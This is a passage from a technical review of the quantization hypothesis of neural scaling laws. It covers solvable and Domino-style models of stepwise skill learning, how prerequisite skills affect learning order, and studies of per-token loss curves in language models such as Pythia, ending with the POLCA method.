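and the correct output is the same sum, over all the subtasks, with a fixed number $S$ in place of each product $a_k b_k$. Training only has to raise each product, the skill strength $R_k$, from a small starting value to $S$. This simplifies the problem in two important ways. The model never has to discover the relevant bits, because the skill functions already contain them. And since only one skill function is nonzero on any input, learning one skill has no effect on the others. Nam and colleagues also used squared error instead of cross-entropy.

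If $a_k$ and $b_k$ start out equal and gradient descent takes very small steps, then with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\frac{dR_k}{dt} = 2\eta\, p_k R_k (S - R_k), \qquad \frac{R_k(t)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right) e^{-2\eta p_k S t}}$$

The solution is an S-shaped curve. The gradient for $a_k$ is proportional to $b_k$ and vice versa, so both grow slowly while they are small, and each speeds up the other as it grows. Nanda and Lieberum had given much the same explanation for the parts of an induction circuit. If a single parameter replaced the product, the skill would improve fastest at the start, with no plateau. The suddenness in this model therefore comes from multiplying parameters in successive layers, not from the skill being indivisible. *Position* (2025), which argues that theorists should study simple layered models of this kind first, also attributes emergence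 to training dynamics.

How suddenly a skill is learned depends on its starting strength. If that is a millionth of the target, the skill takes about 1.8 times as long to reach 5 per cent of the target as it does to go from 5 to 95 per cent. Both times are proportional to $1/p_k$, so rare skills start late and also rise slowly. For $\alpha = 0.4$, by the time 100 skills have passed 95 per cent, about 36 more are between 5 and 95 per cent. Nam and colleagues call training "stage-like" if the model finishes each skill before it starts the next. That requires a small enough starting strength, and it has to be smaller for skills later in the sequence. A run of ones followed by zeros is therefore an idealisation even in a model with perfectly separate skills.

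The scaling laws still hold. Nam and colleagues proved the same exponents for training time, data and parameters that Michaud and colleagues had derived less formally, provided the other resources are plentiful enough. Compute is the product of parameters and training time, and with the best balance of the two, its exponent is $\alpha/(\alpha+2)$. For $\alpha = 0.4$, halving the loss takes 64 times the compute.

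The exponent for time, however, does not depend on the S-shape. It follows from every skill having the same learning curve, stretched in proportion to $1/p_k$. The evidence for discreteness on this dataset comes from the curves for individual subtasks, not from the slope of the average.

### How well it describes trained networks

A real network has to discover each skill function, which takes extra time, data and neurons. Nam and colleagues accounted for this by adding one adjustable constant for each resource. They set the constants using networks trained on a single subtask, then used them to predict how networks would learn five subtasks, with 32 task bits, three-bit subsets and $\alpha = 0.6$.

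The constants show roughly how much training time, data and width a network needs to learn a quantum in this setting. Learning was 22 times slower than if the skill functions had been available from the start. Each skill took about four hidden neurons and about 800 samples, compared with about 20 samples for a program that checks all 4,960 possible subsets. With these values, the model predicted fairly well when each of the five skills would appear as training time, data or width increased.

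Trained networks started to learn each skill at about the predicted time but took longer than predicted to finish, because several neurons contribute to a skill and some of them improve late. With fewer than 800 samples of a skill, networks learned less of it than predicted, so the improvement with more data was even more abrupt than in the model. Nam and colleagues speculated that networks treat a few samples of a rare skill as noise. Results for width varied a lot between runs, and networks sometimes devoted neurons to a rare skill instead of a more common one. This fits the noisy parameter scaling in the 2023 experiment.

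They also trained a transformer on five subtasks with $\alpha = 0.9$. The time each skill took to reach 5 per cent of its full strength was proportional to $k^{\alpha+1}$, and hence to $1/p_k$, the relation that Michaud and colleagues had expected but not found. However, the most common subtask was only about 21 times as frequent as the rarest, a much narrower range than in the 2023 experiment.

The solvable model also suggests a source for the rest of the discrepancy in $\alpha_S$. The predicted exponents assume infinitely many skills, each rarer than the last. With a finite number of skills, the curve gets steeper towards the end, as it did with Hutter's list of words. Nam and colleagues derived a correction for this and found that it mattered for $\alpha = 0.1$ even with 50,000 skills.

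Michaud and colleagues used only 500 subtasks. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the correction raises the predicted $\alpha_S$ from 0.29 to 0.36 once a network has learned ten subtasks, and to 0.60 once it has learned a hundred. If learning times are also proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$, these predictions rise to 0.45 and 0.74. The measured value of 0.45 is therefore not surprising, although the exact figure depends on which part of the curve one fits.

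A finite list of subtasks could also explain why $\alpha_D$ was too high for small $\alpha$ even though the number of learned subtasks grew as predicted. But it can't be the full explanation, because it should also steepen the curve for parameters, and the parameter exponent was too low for small $\alpha$.

The solvable model's most artificial feature is that it contains the skills from the start. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-layer network that has to learn them. Its inputs are random points in a high-dimensional space instead of bit strings, and the correct output is a weighted sum of many functions, each depending on the position along one hidden direction. They proved that the network learns each direction abruptly, at a time they could calculate. If the weights in the sum follow a power law,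 the total loss follows a smooth scaling law. Abrupt learning therefore does not require supplying the skills in advance or using parity. However, the target is still a sum of separate parts, and it remains an open question whether language has a similar structure.

### Progress behind a flat loss curve

When a network trains on a single sparse parity problem, its loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Barak and colleagues argued that gradient descent makes steady progress throughout the plateau, although this progress is not visible in the loss. They rejected the explanation that the curve suggests, which is that the network learns nothing for a long time and then finds the answer by chance.

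The progress comes from a small difference in the gradients. Suppose a hidden neuron starts with equal weights on five bits, each coded as 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two, which is their parity in this coding. The direction and strength of gradient descent's initial push on each weight depend on the average, over all 32 inputs, of the correct answer multiplied by that weight's effect on the neuron's output. This average is 0.19 for the two relevant weights and −0.06 for the other three. Neither relevant bit predicts the answer on its own, but the gradient already differs between relevant and irrelevant bits.

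Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, and training gradually amplifies it. With many bits and a larger hidden subset, the push on the relevant weights is far weaker, so they need many steps to separate from the others. Until they do, the network's answers are hardly better than guesses. To detect this hidden progress, Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values, and this distance grew while the loss was still flat. They also proved that the loss has such a plateau in a simplified network.

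The solvable model behaves in the same way. If a skill starts at a millionth of its full strength, its strength grows about 230-fold in the first half of the time it takes to reach 5 per cent, but the loss on that skill falls by less than 0.05 per cent. The loss curve therefore looks flat during this period, even though the logarithm of the strength rises in a straight line.

The network's performance changes abruptly, but the parameters behind it change gradually. This is a serious objection to reading the sudden drops in loss as proof that knowledge itself is discrete. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a quantum is a unit of what the network can do, and that weights that have begun to separate but do not yet improve its answers are not a skill. But this reply requires deciding how much improvement counts. Michaud and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 bits, which is sensible for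 parity, where the loss starts at 1 bit and ends near zero, but they offered no general criterion. Michaud conceded in *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* (2026) that discreteness has no formal definition here.

One way to define discreteness is by whether a partly learned skill can persist after training has finished. In the model of Nam and colleagues, dozens of skills can be partly learned during training, but if training continues long enough with unlimited data, at most one remains so. This is because the model assumes that each skill gets all the neurons it needs before the next gets any, so only the last skill can be left with too few. Trained networks followed that strict order only roughly. Still, researchers could test for discreteness in this sense by training networks of different sizes to completion and counting the skills that remain partly learned.

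## Learning order when units depend on each other

In multitask sparse parity, solving one subtask doesn't help with any other, so frequency is the only obvious reason for a network to learn one first. But most human skills build on other skills. People learn addition before long multiplication, however often long multiplication comes up, because they need addition to do it. The 2023 model doesn't account for prerequisites, since Michaud and colleagues assumed that networks learn quanta "in order of decreasing use frequency".

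Skills can also affect when other skills are learned, even if neither needs the other, because a network learns all of them by changing the same parameters. On a learning curve, this interference can look like dependence. Nam and colleagues speculated that interference has little effect on the toy dataset because common skills improve so much faster than rare ones that a network learns them at different times. That would explain why their model of separate skills describes trained networks fairly well. But interference can change the scaling exponents even if every skill is independent.

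### One skill after another

*Physics of Skill Learning* starts with an experiment on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. With Adam, the rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long expected if learning time were proportional to $1/p$. Performance on it began to improve rapidly only once the network had finished learning the common task. The paper calls this the Domino effect.

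To explain it, the researchers kept the optimiser and replaced the network with a simpler model, the Geometry model. Each task $i$ has a direction $t_i$ in parameter space, and the skill level is how far the parameters have moved in that direction, $s_i = (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot t_i$. The loss is $\sum_i p_i (1-s_i)^2$, so a skill is complete when $s_i = 1$. If there are at least as many parameters as tasks, the directions are at right angles, so progress on one task leaves the other skill levels unchanged.

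With plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rarer of two tasks is then roughly proportional to $1/p$, as assumed in the 2023 model. The result is very different with SignGD, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. Suppose the common task contributes 1.0 to a parameter's gradient and the rare task contributes −0.1. The sum is 0.9, so the parameter moves exactly as it would without the rare task. The same is true of almost every parameter until the common task is nearly complete and its gradient has shrunk. The rare task then determines the signs, and because SignGD ignores the size of the gradient, the network learns it as fast as it learned the common one. Learning both tasks therefore takes about twice as long as learning the common one alone, no matter how rare the other is. Adam is a smoothed relative of SignGD,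 and its learning times lie between those of gradient descent and SignGD.

The Domino model takes this to its limit. If each skill is far more common than the next, the network learns strictly one at a time and spends the same number of steps on each. The number of skills $n$ is then proportional to the number of steps $S$, and substituting this into the loss formula gives

$$L(S) - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha} \propto S^{-\alpha}$$

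So $\alpha_S = \alpha$, the same as the exponent for parameters. (The paper writes the frequencies as $k^{-\alpha}$, so its $\alpha$ is $\alpha+1$ here and its result reads $\alpha_S = \alpha - 1$.)

| | 2023 model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to reach the $n$-th quantum | proportional to $n^{\alpha+1}$ | proportional to $n$ |
| $\alpha_S$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | $\alpha$ |
| $\alpha_S$ for $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.29 | 0.40 |
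| Steps needed to halve the reducible loss for $\alpha = 0.4$ | 11.3 times | 5.7 times |

Power-law frequencies do not satisfy the assumption behind the Domino model. For $\alpha = 0.4$, the hundredth quantum is only 1.4 per cent more common than the next. The exponent can survive this, however, as one can see from the paper's intermediate Resource model. There $u_i = 1 - s_i$ is the part of a skill that is still missing, and

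$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

The fraction is the task's share of the total gradient, $\eta$ is an effective learning rate, and $N_0$ represents movement wasted on noise. If $N_0$ is zero, summing the equations for all tasks cancels the fraction, and the total amount of skill grows at the constant rate $\eta$ regardless of the frequencies. The number of skills is still proportional to the number of steps. If $N_0$ is positive, it matters more as training goes on, because the sum in the denominator shrinks. Once the sum is much smaller than $N_0$, each skill improves at a rate proportional to its frequency, which gives the exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ again.

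The Resource model also shows that $\alpha_S = \alpha$ does not require discrete learning. With $\alpha = 0.4$, no waste and an unlimited supply of skills, about 1,700 skills are between 5 and 95 per cent complete when 100 have passed 95 per cent. In Nam and colleagues' model, the number was 36. The researchers' simulations likewise showed a clear domino effect only when frequencies fell steeply, and only for the first few skills.

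Trained networks seem to fall between the two models. The 2023 model predicts learning times proportional to $p_k^{-1}$, while the Domino model predicts $p_k^{-1/(\alpha+1)}$, or $p_k^{-0.71}$ for $\alpha = 0.4$. The 2023 experiment measured an exponent of −0.81, and one would expect an intermediate value from the Adam optimizer.

Another experiment in the same paper tested whether shared parameters cause the delay. The researchers trained networks to output $x^2$ and $y^2$ from $x$ and $y$, with $y$ set to zero 99 per cent of the time. Over 100 runs, ordinary networks clearly learned the two tasks in sequence, while networks with separate parameters for each task did not. At least in this case, the networks learned the rare task later because both tasks used the same parameters.

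A network with fewer parameters than skills faces a worse problem, because the directions can no longer all be at right angles. Progress on a common skill can then undo progress on a rare one, and some skills in the Geometry model ended up worse than guessing. The choice of optimiser affects which skills suffer. With the Lion optimiser, the model learned many skills either completely or not at all, but it missed some frequent skills and learned some rarer ones. The researchers conjecture that today's language models also have fewer parameters than skills. If so, they might learn in discrete units but not in the orderly sequence of the second claim.

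### When a skill needs its parts

None of the delays so far involve real dependence. To look for it, *Physics of Skill Learning* trained a small network to output three parities of the same string: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The third began to improve just after the network had mastered the other two. This order alone doesn't establish dependence, because a four-bit parity is harder and has a weaker gradient at first, so interference could have delayed it. But when the paper replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but unrelated to the first two tasks, the network took much longer to learn it, so the two small parities had evidently helped with the larger one.

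*On the creation of narrow AI* reports a more extreme case. In its compositional version of multitask sparse parity, the subtasks use separate sets of bits, and more than one control bit can be on. The answer is the parity of all the bits in the active subtasks. Suppose subtask 1 uses task bits 1, 2 and 5 and subtask 2 uses bits 3, 4 and 6. For the task bits 101101, the answer is 1 if either control bit is on alone. If both are on, the answer is the parity of all six bits, which is 0 because four of them are ones.

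The main experiment had 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each. The composite task was the parity of all 16 subtask bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64 and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, so finding the composite from scratch is far harder. When the training data contained the four subtasks and the composite in equal shares, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite within 2 billion samples, typically needing no more than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion samples.

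Frequency alone does not always determine the order in which networks learn skills. Removing the simple subtasks raised the composite task's share of the data from 20 to 100 per cent, but networks went from usually learning the composite task to never learning it.

The first hidden layer likely computes the four small parities, and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the composite much faster than networks with one. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned it from the mixed data, so the simple subtasks must help in some other way too. The paper calls its task "fairly contrived" and notes that in many domains, such as self-driving cars, narrow training data are enough.

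One possible defence of the frequency order is to count a unit's indirect uses as well as its direct ones. If addition is part of multiplication, every sample that requires multiplication also requires addition. A prerequisite is then at least as frequent as anything that builds on it, so the order of frequency cannot conflict with the order of dependence.

The problem with this defence is that use frequency depends on what the network has already learned as well as on the data, as the composite parity shows. Use frequency counts only the samples on which a quantum improves prediction. Every composite sample requires all four small parities, and any three are useless without the fourth. If the data contain only the composite, the use frequency of each small parity is therefore zero until the network has learned the other three, and then it is 100 per cent.

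Other theories make prerequisites an explicit rule. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a model acquires a higher-level skill only if it has all the required lower-level skills and has learned at least one concept associated with the new skill. The Resource model can include prerequisites by adding a factor that holds a skill back while they are missing. In a simulation of three tasks, where the second needed the first and the third needed the second, the model learned the rarest task first and the most common one last.

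### Frequency divided by difficulty

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* combines frequency and dependence in one formula. Consider the direction in parameter space that would build a missing quantum $q$. Each training step moves the parameters in that direction by about $\eta\, p_q s_q$. Here $p_q$ is the fraction of samples that require the quantum, which the paper calls its demand, and $s_q$ measures how strongly the gradient on those samples points the right way. If the quantum is a distance $d_q$ away, the time needed to learn it is

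$$T_q \approx \frac{d_q}{\eta\, p_q s_q} \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}, \qquad \kappa_q = \frac{d_q}{s_q}$$

$\kappa_q$ is the conditional complexity of quantum $q$, or how hard it is to learn for a network that has already learned certain other quanta. The paper's example is the function $x^8$. Learning it directly may be very hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times in a row. If $\kappa_q$ is the same for every quantum and never changes, the formula reduces to the $1/p$ of the 2023 model.

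To test the formula, the researchers arranged parity tasks in trees. Each task has two bits of its own. The answer to a root task is the parity of its bits. The answer to any other task is the NAND of its parent's answer and the parity of its own bits, so it is 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The researchers used NAND because combining parities with parity would produce a larger parity, in which the order of the steps makes no difference. The network receives the bits and a code for the task, but no information about the tree.

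The 64 parity tasks mentioned earlier had no parents. The correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time was the strongest from five runs. Two other seeds gave −0.77 and −0.71, and two other ways of assigning frequencies to tasks gave −0.71 and −0.63. Every task was a two-bit parity, so frequency only roughly determines the learning order even when tasks are equally complicated.

In the next experiment, each tree had only a root and one layer of children, and the researchers varied how often the network saw child tasks relative to parent tasks. When children were 1.1 times as frequent, the networks learned the parent first in all 96 cases, although frequency alone would favour the child. The child came first in 7 cases at twice the frequency and in 73 at five times. The parent is therefore not a strict prerequisite, since a network that sees the child often enough can learn it directly,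 as a function of four bits. Under the formula, the child comes first if its advantage in frequency outweighs its disadvantage in complexity. In most of these cases, that disadvantage was evidently a factor of between two and five.

Depth made little difference in a larger hierarchy of 60 tasks. Learning time scaled with task frequency as about $p^{-0.98}$, and each additional level made it only 14 per cent longer. Frequency alone explained 91 per cent of the variation in learning time, and adding depth raised this to 93 per cent. By contrast, learning the 16-bit composite depended on learning its parts first.

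The difference is probably due to NAND. If both inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, a network that has learned neither has a loss of 0.81 bits. If it has learned one, the loss falls to 0.5 bits, because half the time that input is 0, which determines the output. Learning only some of the inputs to a parity task doesn't lower the loss. Because learning either input of a NAND lowers the loss by itself, the network doesn't need to see that input first as a separate task. Real skills presumably range between these two cases, so prerequisites may matter much more for some skills than for others.

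The same calculation predicts that the loss on a task with two parts should fall in two steps. The researchers checked this with 32 tasks. Each task was the NAND of one private bit and a three-bit parity shared with seven other tasks. On the task they highlight, the network learned the private bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near 0.5 bits until the network learned the shared parity, around step 12,550. This result comes from a single run, and the plateau does not prove that the network computes the two parts separately. Still, the height of a plateau is a much more specific prediction than a power law.

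The tree structure also offers a reason for the third claim of the hypothesis, the power law in use frequencies. Suppose each quantum leads to $\rho$ more specialised ones, and each of those is required $\beta$ times less often than its parent. Down to depth $d$ there are roughly $\rho^d$ quanta, so a quantum at that depth has a rank $k$ of about $\rho^d$ and a frequency proportional to $\beta^{-d}$. Eliminating $d$ gives

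$$p_k \propto k^{-\log\beta/\log\rho}, \qquad \alpha + 1 = \frac{\log \beta}{\log \rho}$$

With two children per quantum and a frequency that falls by a factor of 2.3 at each level, $\alpha$ is 0.2. The number of skills grows exponentially with depth while the frequency of each falls exponentially, and combining the two gives the power law. This only replaces one assumption with another, but it is arguably easier to believe that there are many specialised skills, each rarely used, than that use frequencies happen to follow a power law.

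The fitted exponents mentioned earlier came from trees like these with a known $\alpha$. They were within 6 per cent of the predictions for parameters and 10 to 27 per cent off for data. The data results support the theory less than those percentages suggest. For $\alpha = 0.34$, for example, the predicted data exponent was 0.25 and the fitted one was 0.29, but the slope was 0.43 in the earlier half of the fitted range and only 0.12 in the later half. A curve that bends this much is poor evidence for a power law, whatever its average slope.

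### The order in language models

This evidence comes from parity tasks and simplified models, except for a small transformer that writes numbers in words, from which the same researchers recovered candidate units. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* studies real language models and proposes an "implicit curriculum", in which different models acquire skills in the same stable order, learning simple skills before the skills that combine them. The paper describes this as a stronger claim than the Quantization Hypothesis.

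The researchers examined ten open models from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia), with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a word plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks, most of which chain simple ones together. One composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 snapshots of each model, taken within the first trillion tokens of training, and counted a task as learned at the first snapshot where accuracy exceeded 80 per cent.

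The order was similar across models, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.81 over all 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by many simple string operations and finding facts in a passage. Multi-step arithmetic came late.

The implications of this agreement for the Quantization Hypothesis are less clear. The orders for Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87, even though Amber trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal's data emphasized code. If frequency determines the order, different data should produce different orders, unless these basic skills are about equally useful in both datasets. Conditional complexity could also explain the agreement, since reversing a word is harder than copying it regardless of the training text. The study did not estimate how often the training text requires each skill, so it cannot separate these explanations.

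The agreement also depends on how one defines learning. When the researchers counted a skill as learned once a model reached 50 or 80 per cent of its own best accuracy, the average correlation dropped to 0.53 and 0.50 respectively, and for some pairs of models it was below 0.1. They argue that a fixed threshold is better, because a weak model can reach half of a low maximum early without being able to do the task. That seems reasonable, but a fixed threshold has its own bias. Tasks that a model never learned all tied for last place, so two models could agree about tasks that were too hard for both.

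Composite skills appeared no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite came before one of its parts, and in 3 it came before both. All three involved naming a first letter. The example given for that simple task is a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the simple task may have been harder than the composites.

The 54 cases are weaker evidence for dependence than they seem. If a model performs each of two steps correctly 85 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right 72 per cent of the time. Each part is above the 80 per cent threshold, but the composite is below it. Composites would therefore tend to cross the threshold later even if learning the parts didn't help the model learn the whole, and even if every skill improved gradually. The parity experiments avoid this problem because the researchers changed the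 training data and observed what happened to the composite.

The study also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would develop during training, using tasks that the model represents internally in a similar way. Predictions that could draw on all the other tasks were good, with an average $R^2$ between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. When only simple tasks were available, the typical error grew in every model, by an average of 13.5 percentage points. A model may therefore have to learn separately how to combine skills, and a supporter of the hypothesis could count this ability as a further quantum. But we should expect some of the extra error anyway, because a model has more chances to fail when a task has more steps.

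### Does dependence rescue the hypothesis?

If units depend on each other, a frequent skill that a model learns late is not necessarily a counterexample to the hypothesis, because the model may have had to learn a prerequisite first. The first claim, that knowledge consists of discrete units, is unaffected because it does not concern order. Only the second claim has to change, so that models learn units in order of frequency divided by conditional complexity rather than frequency alone.

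However, the new claim is much easier to fit to any result, because nobody has an independent measure of conditional complexity for skills in language. If researchers estimate it from when a model learned a skill, the formula can fit any learning order. Forecasting also becomes harder, because researchers would have to estimate how often a new skill would be useful and also know what it builds on and whether the model has those parts.

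The claim becomes more testable if researchers control the training data. They could measure how long a network takes to learn a parent task and a child task at one ratio of frequencies, use those times to estimate the tasks' complexities, and predict the ratio at which the learning order will reverse. With language models, they could train several copies on text that differs only in how often it requires one skill, then check whether the models learn that skill earlier or later by the predicted amount while the timing of unrelated skills stays the same. It would count against the theory if the order did not change, or if removing the supposed parts of a skill did not affect when models learned it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* relied on existing training runs, which allow comparisons between models but not this kind of experiment.

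Even a successful test of this sort would not show whether learning is discrete. In the Resource model, skills have an order and can have prerequisites, yet well over a thousand of them can be half-learned at once. The plateau at half a bit is more informative, because a network that improved gradually on both parts would not be expected to plateau there. With language, researchers do not know the parts of a prediction beforehand, so they cannot calculate where the plateaus should be, but they can look for steps in the loss on individual tokens.

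## How loss on individual tokens falls in language models

If predicting each token takes exactly one quantum, the loss on a given token should be constant across models that lack the quantum, drop at the size where models acquire it, and stay constant at a lower value in all larger models. The same pattern should appear over a single training run. Researchers can check this without knowing what the quanta are, by recording the loss on the same tokens at many model sizes or training steps.

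### Losses in the Pythia models

For this check, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the test set of The Pile, the text collection used to train the models. The models have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens into vectors and back.

Tokens with losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But these tokens contribute little to the mean, since one token with a loss of 8 bits adds as much as 80 tokens at 0.1 bits. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, which the model had given a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. Michaud and colleagues examined 143 snapshots of each of four models and found that the share of near-zero losses also grew during training.

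In multitask sparse parity, losses form two peaks, one near zero and one near 1 bit. The Pythia losses do not have two peaks. This rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which every token has the same loss before a model learns its quantum and the same lower loss afterwards. It is only weak evidence against quanta in general, because both losses can vary between tokens. Without the relevant quantum, a model might have a loss of 3 bits on a common word and 12 bits on a rare surname. Even a perfect model would still have some loss on the name a novelist gives a character. Over millions of tokens, such differences could easily blur two peaks into one broad distribution. For the same reason, the tokens with the highest losses do not necessarily have the most room for improvement.

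Following individual tokens from one model to the next is more informative. On some tokens, the loss fell steeply at one model size, but more typically it improved at several. However, each curve has only seven points, and each model is on average 2.6 times as large as the one before, so an apparent jump could be a gradual improvement between two model sizes. Michaud and colleagues also noted that some jumps could be noise, which they could have tested by training each model with several seeds.

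Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed individual tokens through five training runs and found that the loss on them often rose or fell suddenly, at similar times in different runs. The hypothesis predicts the falls but not the rises, because a model that only adds quanta should never get worse at anything. The rises may happen because a new skill can help on most tokens and hurt on a few. For example, a model that learns to expect "York" after "New" will do worse when the next word is "Delhi", until it learns to use more of the context.

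### One quantum or many

Michaud and colleagues attributed the gradual curves to polygenic samples, on which several quanta improve the prediction. Samples range from monogenic ones, which depend on a single quantum, to those that depend on a great many.

In an invented example, two tokens each start with a loss of 8 bits (a probability of 1 in 256) and end with a loss of 2 bits (1 in 4). The monogenic token needs one quantum, which models learn at 400 million parameters. The polygenic token benefits from five, which models learn at 40 million, 100 million, 400 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. These five quanta reduce its loss by 1, 1.5, 1, 1.5 and 1 bits respectively.

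| Parameters | Loss on monogenic token (bits) | Loss on polygenic token (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 8 | 8 |
| 60 million | 8 | 7 |
| 180 million | 8 | 5.5 |
| 540 million | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1.6 billion | 2 | 3 |
| 4.9 billion | 2 | 2 |

Each model is about three times as large as the last, so on a logarithmic axis the loss on the polygenic token falls in nearly a straight line, even though each quantum lowers it suddenly. Testing more model sizes would reveal the steps, because all models between 100 and 400 million parameters would have the same loss of 5.5 bits. But if the token depended on 60 quanta that each lowered the loss by 0.1 bits, the steps would probably be too small to distinguish from noise.

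This makes the explanation very flexible. Sixty steps of 0.1 bits can match any fall of 6 bits, steady or not, to within 0.1 bits. If every sharp curve counts as monogenic and every gradual one as polygenic, no falling curve can count against the hypothesis. Michaud and colleagues recognised this problem and so conceded that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They added that the classification assumes larger models keep the quanta of smaller ones and add more, whereas scaling might completely change what networks learn.

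The example also assumes that the reductions in loss from different quanta add up. If predicting a token requires several quanta together, as the composite parity task requires all four small parities, the token's loss stays flat until the model has learned the last one and then drops once. A sharp drop therefore doesn't show that a token depends on only one quantum.

The hypothesis is easier to test by looking at many tokens together. A quantum should help predict many tokens, and the loss on all of them should fall when the model learns it. If a much smaller number of shared drops could account for the loss curves of millions of tokens, the hypothesis would explain something that a separate set of steps for each token could not.

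### Fitting one drop to each token

The largest study of single-token curves is by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics and code, and recorded the loss on a fixed set of tokens throughout training. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each token:

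$$\ell(t) \approx \ell_{\text{post}} + \Delta\,\bigl[1 - \sigma(\lambda(t-\tau))\bigr], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{post}}$ is the loss after the drop, $\Delta$ is the drop's size, $\lambda$ is its steepness, and $\tau$, the learning time, is its midpoint. They did the same with the amount of training data in place of time (50 runs on 1 to 35 billion tokens) and with model size (60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters).

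Wang and colleagues aligned the curves at their drops and found that the average drop had nearly the same shape for tokens learned early and tokens learned late. The learning times approximately followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. They could closely reproduce how fast the mean loss fell along all three axes from these times and a single standard drop. Models tended to learn frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens they could predict from a few preceding words before those that required a long context.

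One would expect this if a smooth scaling law averages over many drops at different times. But the formula has exactly one drop, so the fit returns a learning time for any token, even one whose loss falls in a straight line. For the polygenic token above, it would return one broad drop somewhere in the middle. Wang and colleagues describe the formula as a way to extract the main drop from noisy curves, not as an exact law. They also show unfitted curves with visible drops, but they chose those tokens for their strong signal. A more convincing test would also fit each token with alternatives, such as a power law or two successive drops, and compare how well each predicts snapshots left out of the fit. Wang and colleagues released the curves of a million tokens, so other researchers could run this test.

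In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, a skill that starts late also takes proportionally longer to learn, so late drops in loss should be much broader than early ones. If drops take about the same number of steps whenever they occur, the Domino model fits better, because in that model a network spends equal time on each skill.

Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to choose training data. They gave more weight to samples with many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then trained a model on the new mixture from step 2,000. Its validation loss fell 11 per cent faster. This suggests that the learning times contain useful information about the text, but the method would also work if the loss on each token fell gradually, as long as it fell fastest at a predictable time.

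### Splitting a token's loss by direction

A single drop per token cannot separate the skills behind a polygenic token. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for this called POLCA, short for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. They assumed that learning a skill moves the parameters in a particular direction. If so, one can split the change in a token's loss into contributions from different directions, and each contribution may show a sudden drop that the total hides. The method has four steps:

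1. Choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, the researchers calculate the direction in which the loss curves most strongly, at right angles to the directions they already have. These directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The researchers discard any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole of training.
2. Split the change in loss. Between two snapshots with parameters $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$, the change in the loss on token $x$ is approximately $\sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$. For each direction $b$, the first factor is the slope of the token's loss in that direction and the second is how far training has moved. The full method adds a small correction for curvature.
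3. Add up the contributions over time. This gives each token a separate curve, the projected loss, for every direction.
4. Group tokens with similar curves. A clustering algorithm does this separately for each direction and leaves out tokens that fit no group. The researchers first remove tokens whose projected loss rises overall.

Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and training moves the parameters by 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. These movements contribute −0.2 and 0.1 to the change in loss, so the token's loss falls by 0.1. Tokens are grouped separately for each direction, so a token can share one improvement with one set of tokens and another improvement with a different set. The method therefore does not assume that tokens are monogenic. However, the researchers used only 50 directions in a model with more than 9 million parameters,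 so the contributions may not add up to the whole change in loss.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers, where the skills each digit requires are known. In 457 + 268 = 0725, the 7 and the 2 each depend on a carry from the column to their right, while the final 5 does not. Grouping tokens by their total loss curves largely separated the four digit positions but not the carries. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51 per cent of tokens required one, which is barely better than chance, since about 47 per cent of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry when the digits being added are random. With POLCA, the best group was 97 per cent carries and contained 74 per cent of the relevant carry tokens. When the loss was split by individual parameters instead of directions, the best group was at most 79 per cent carries.

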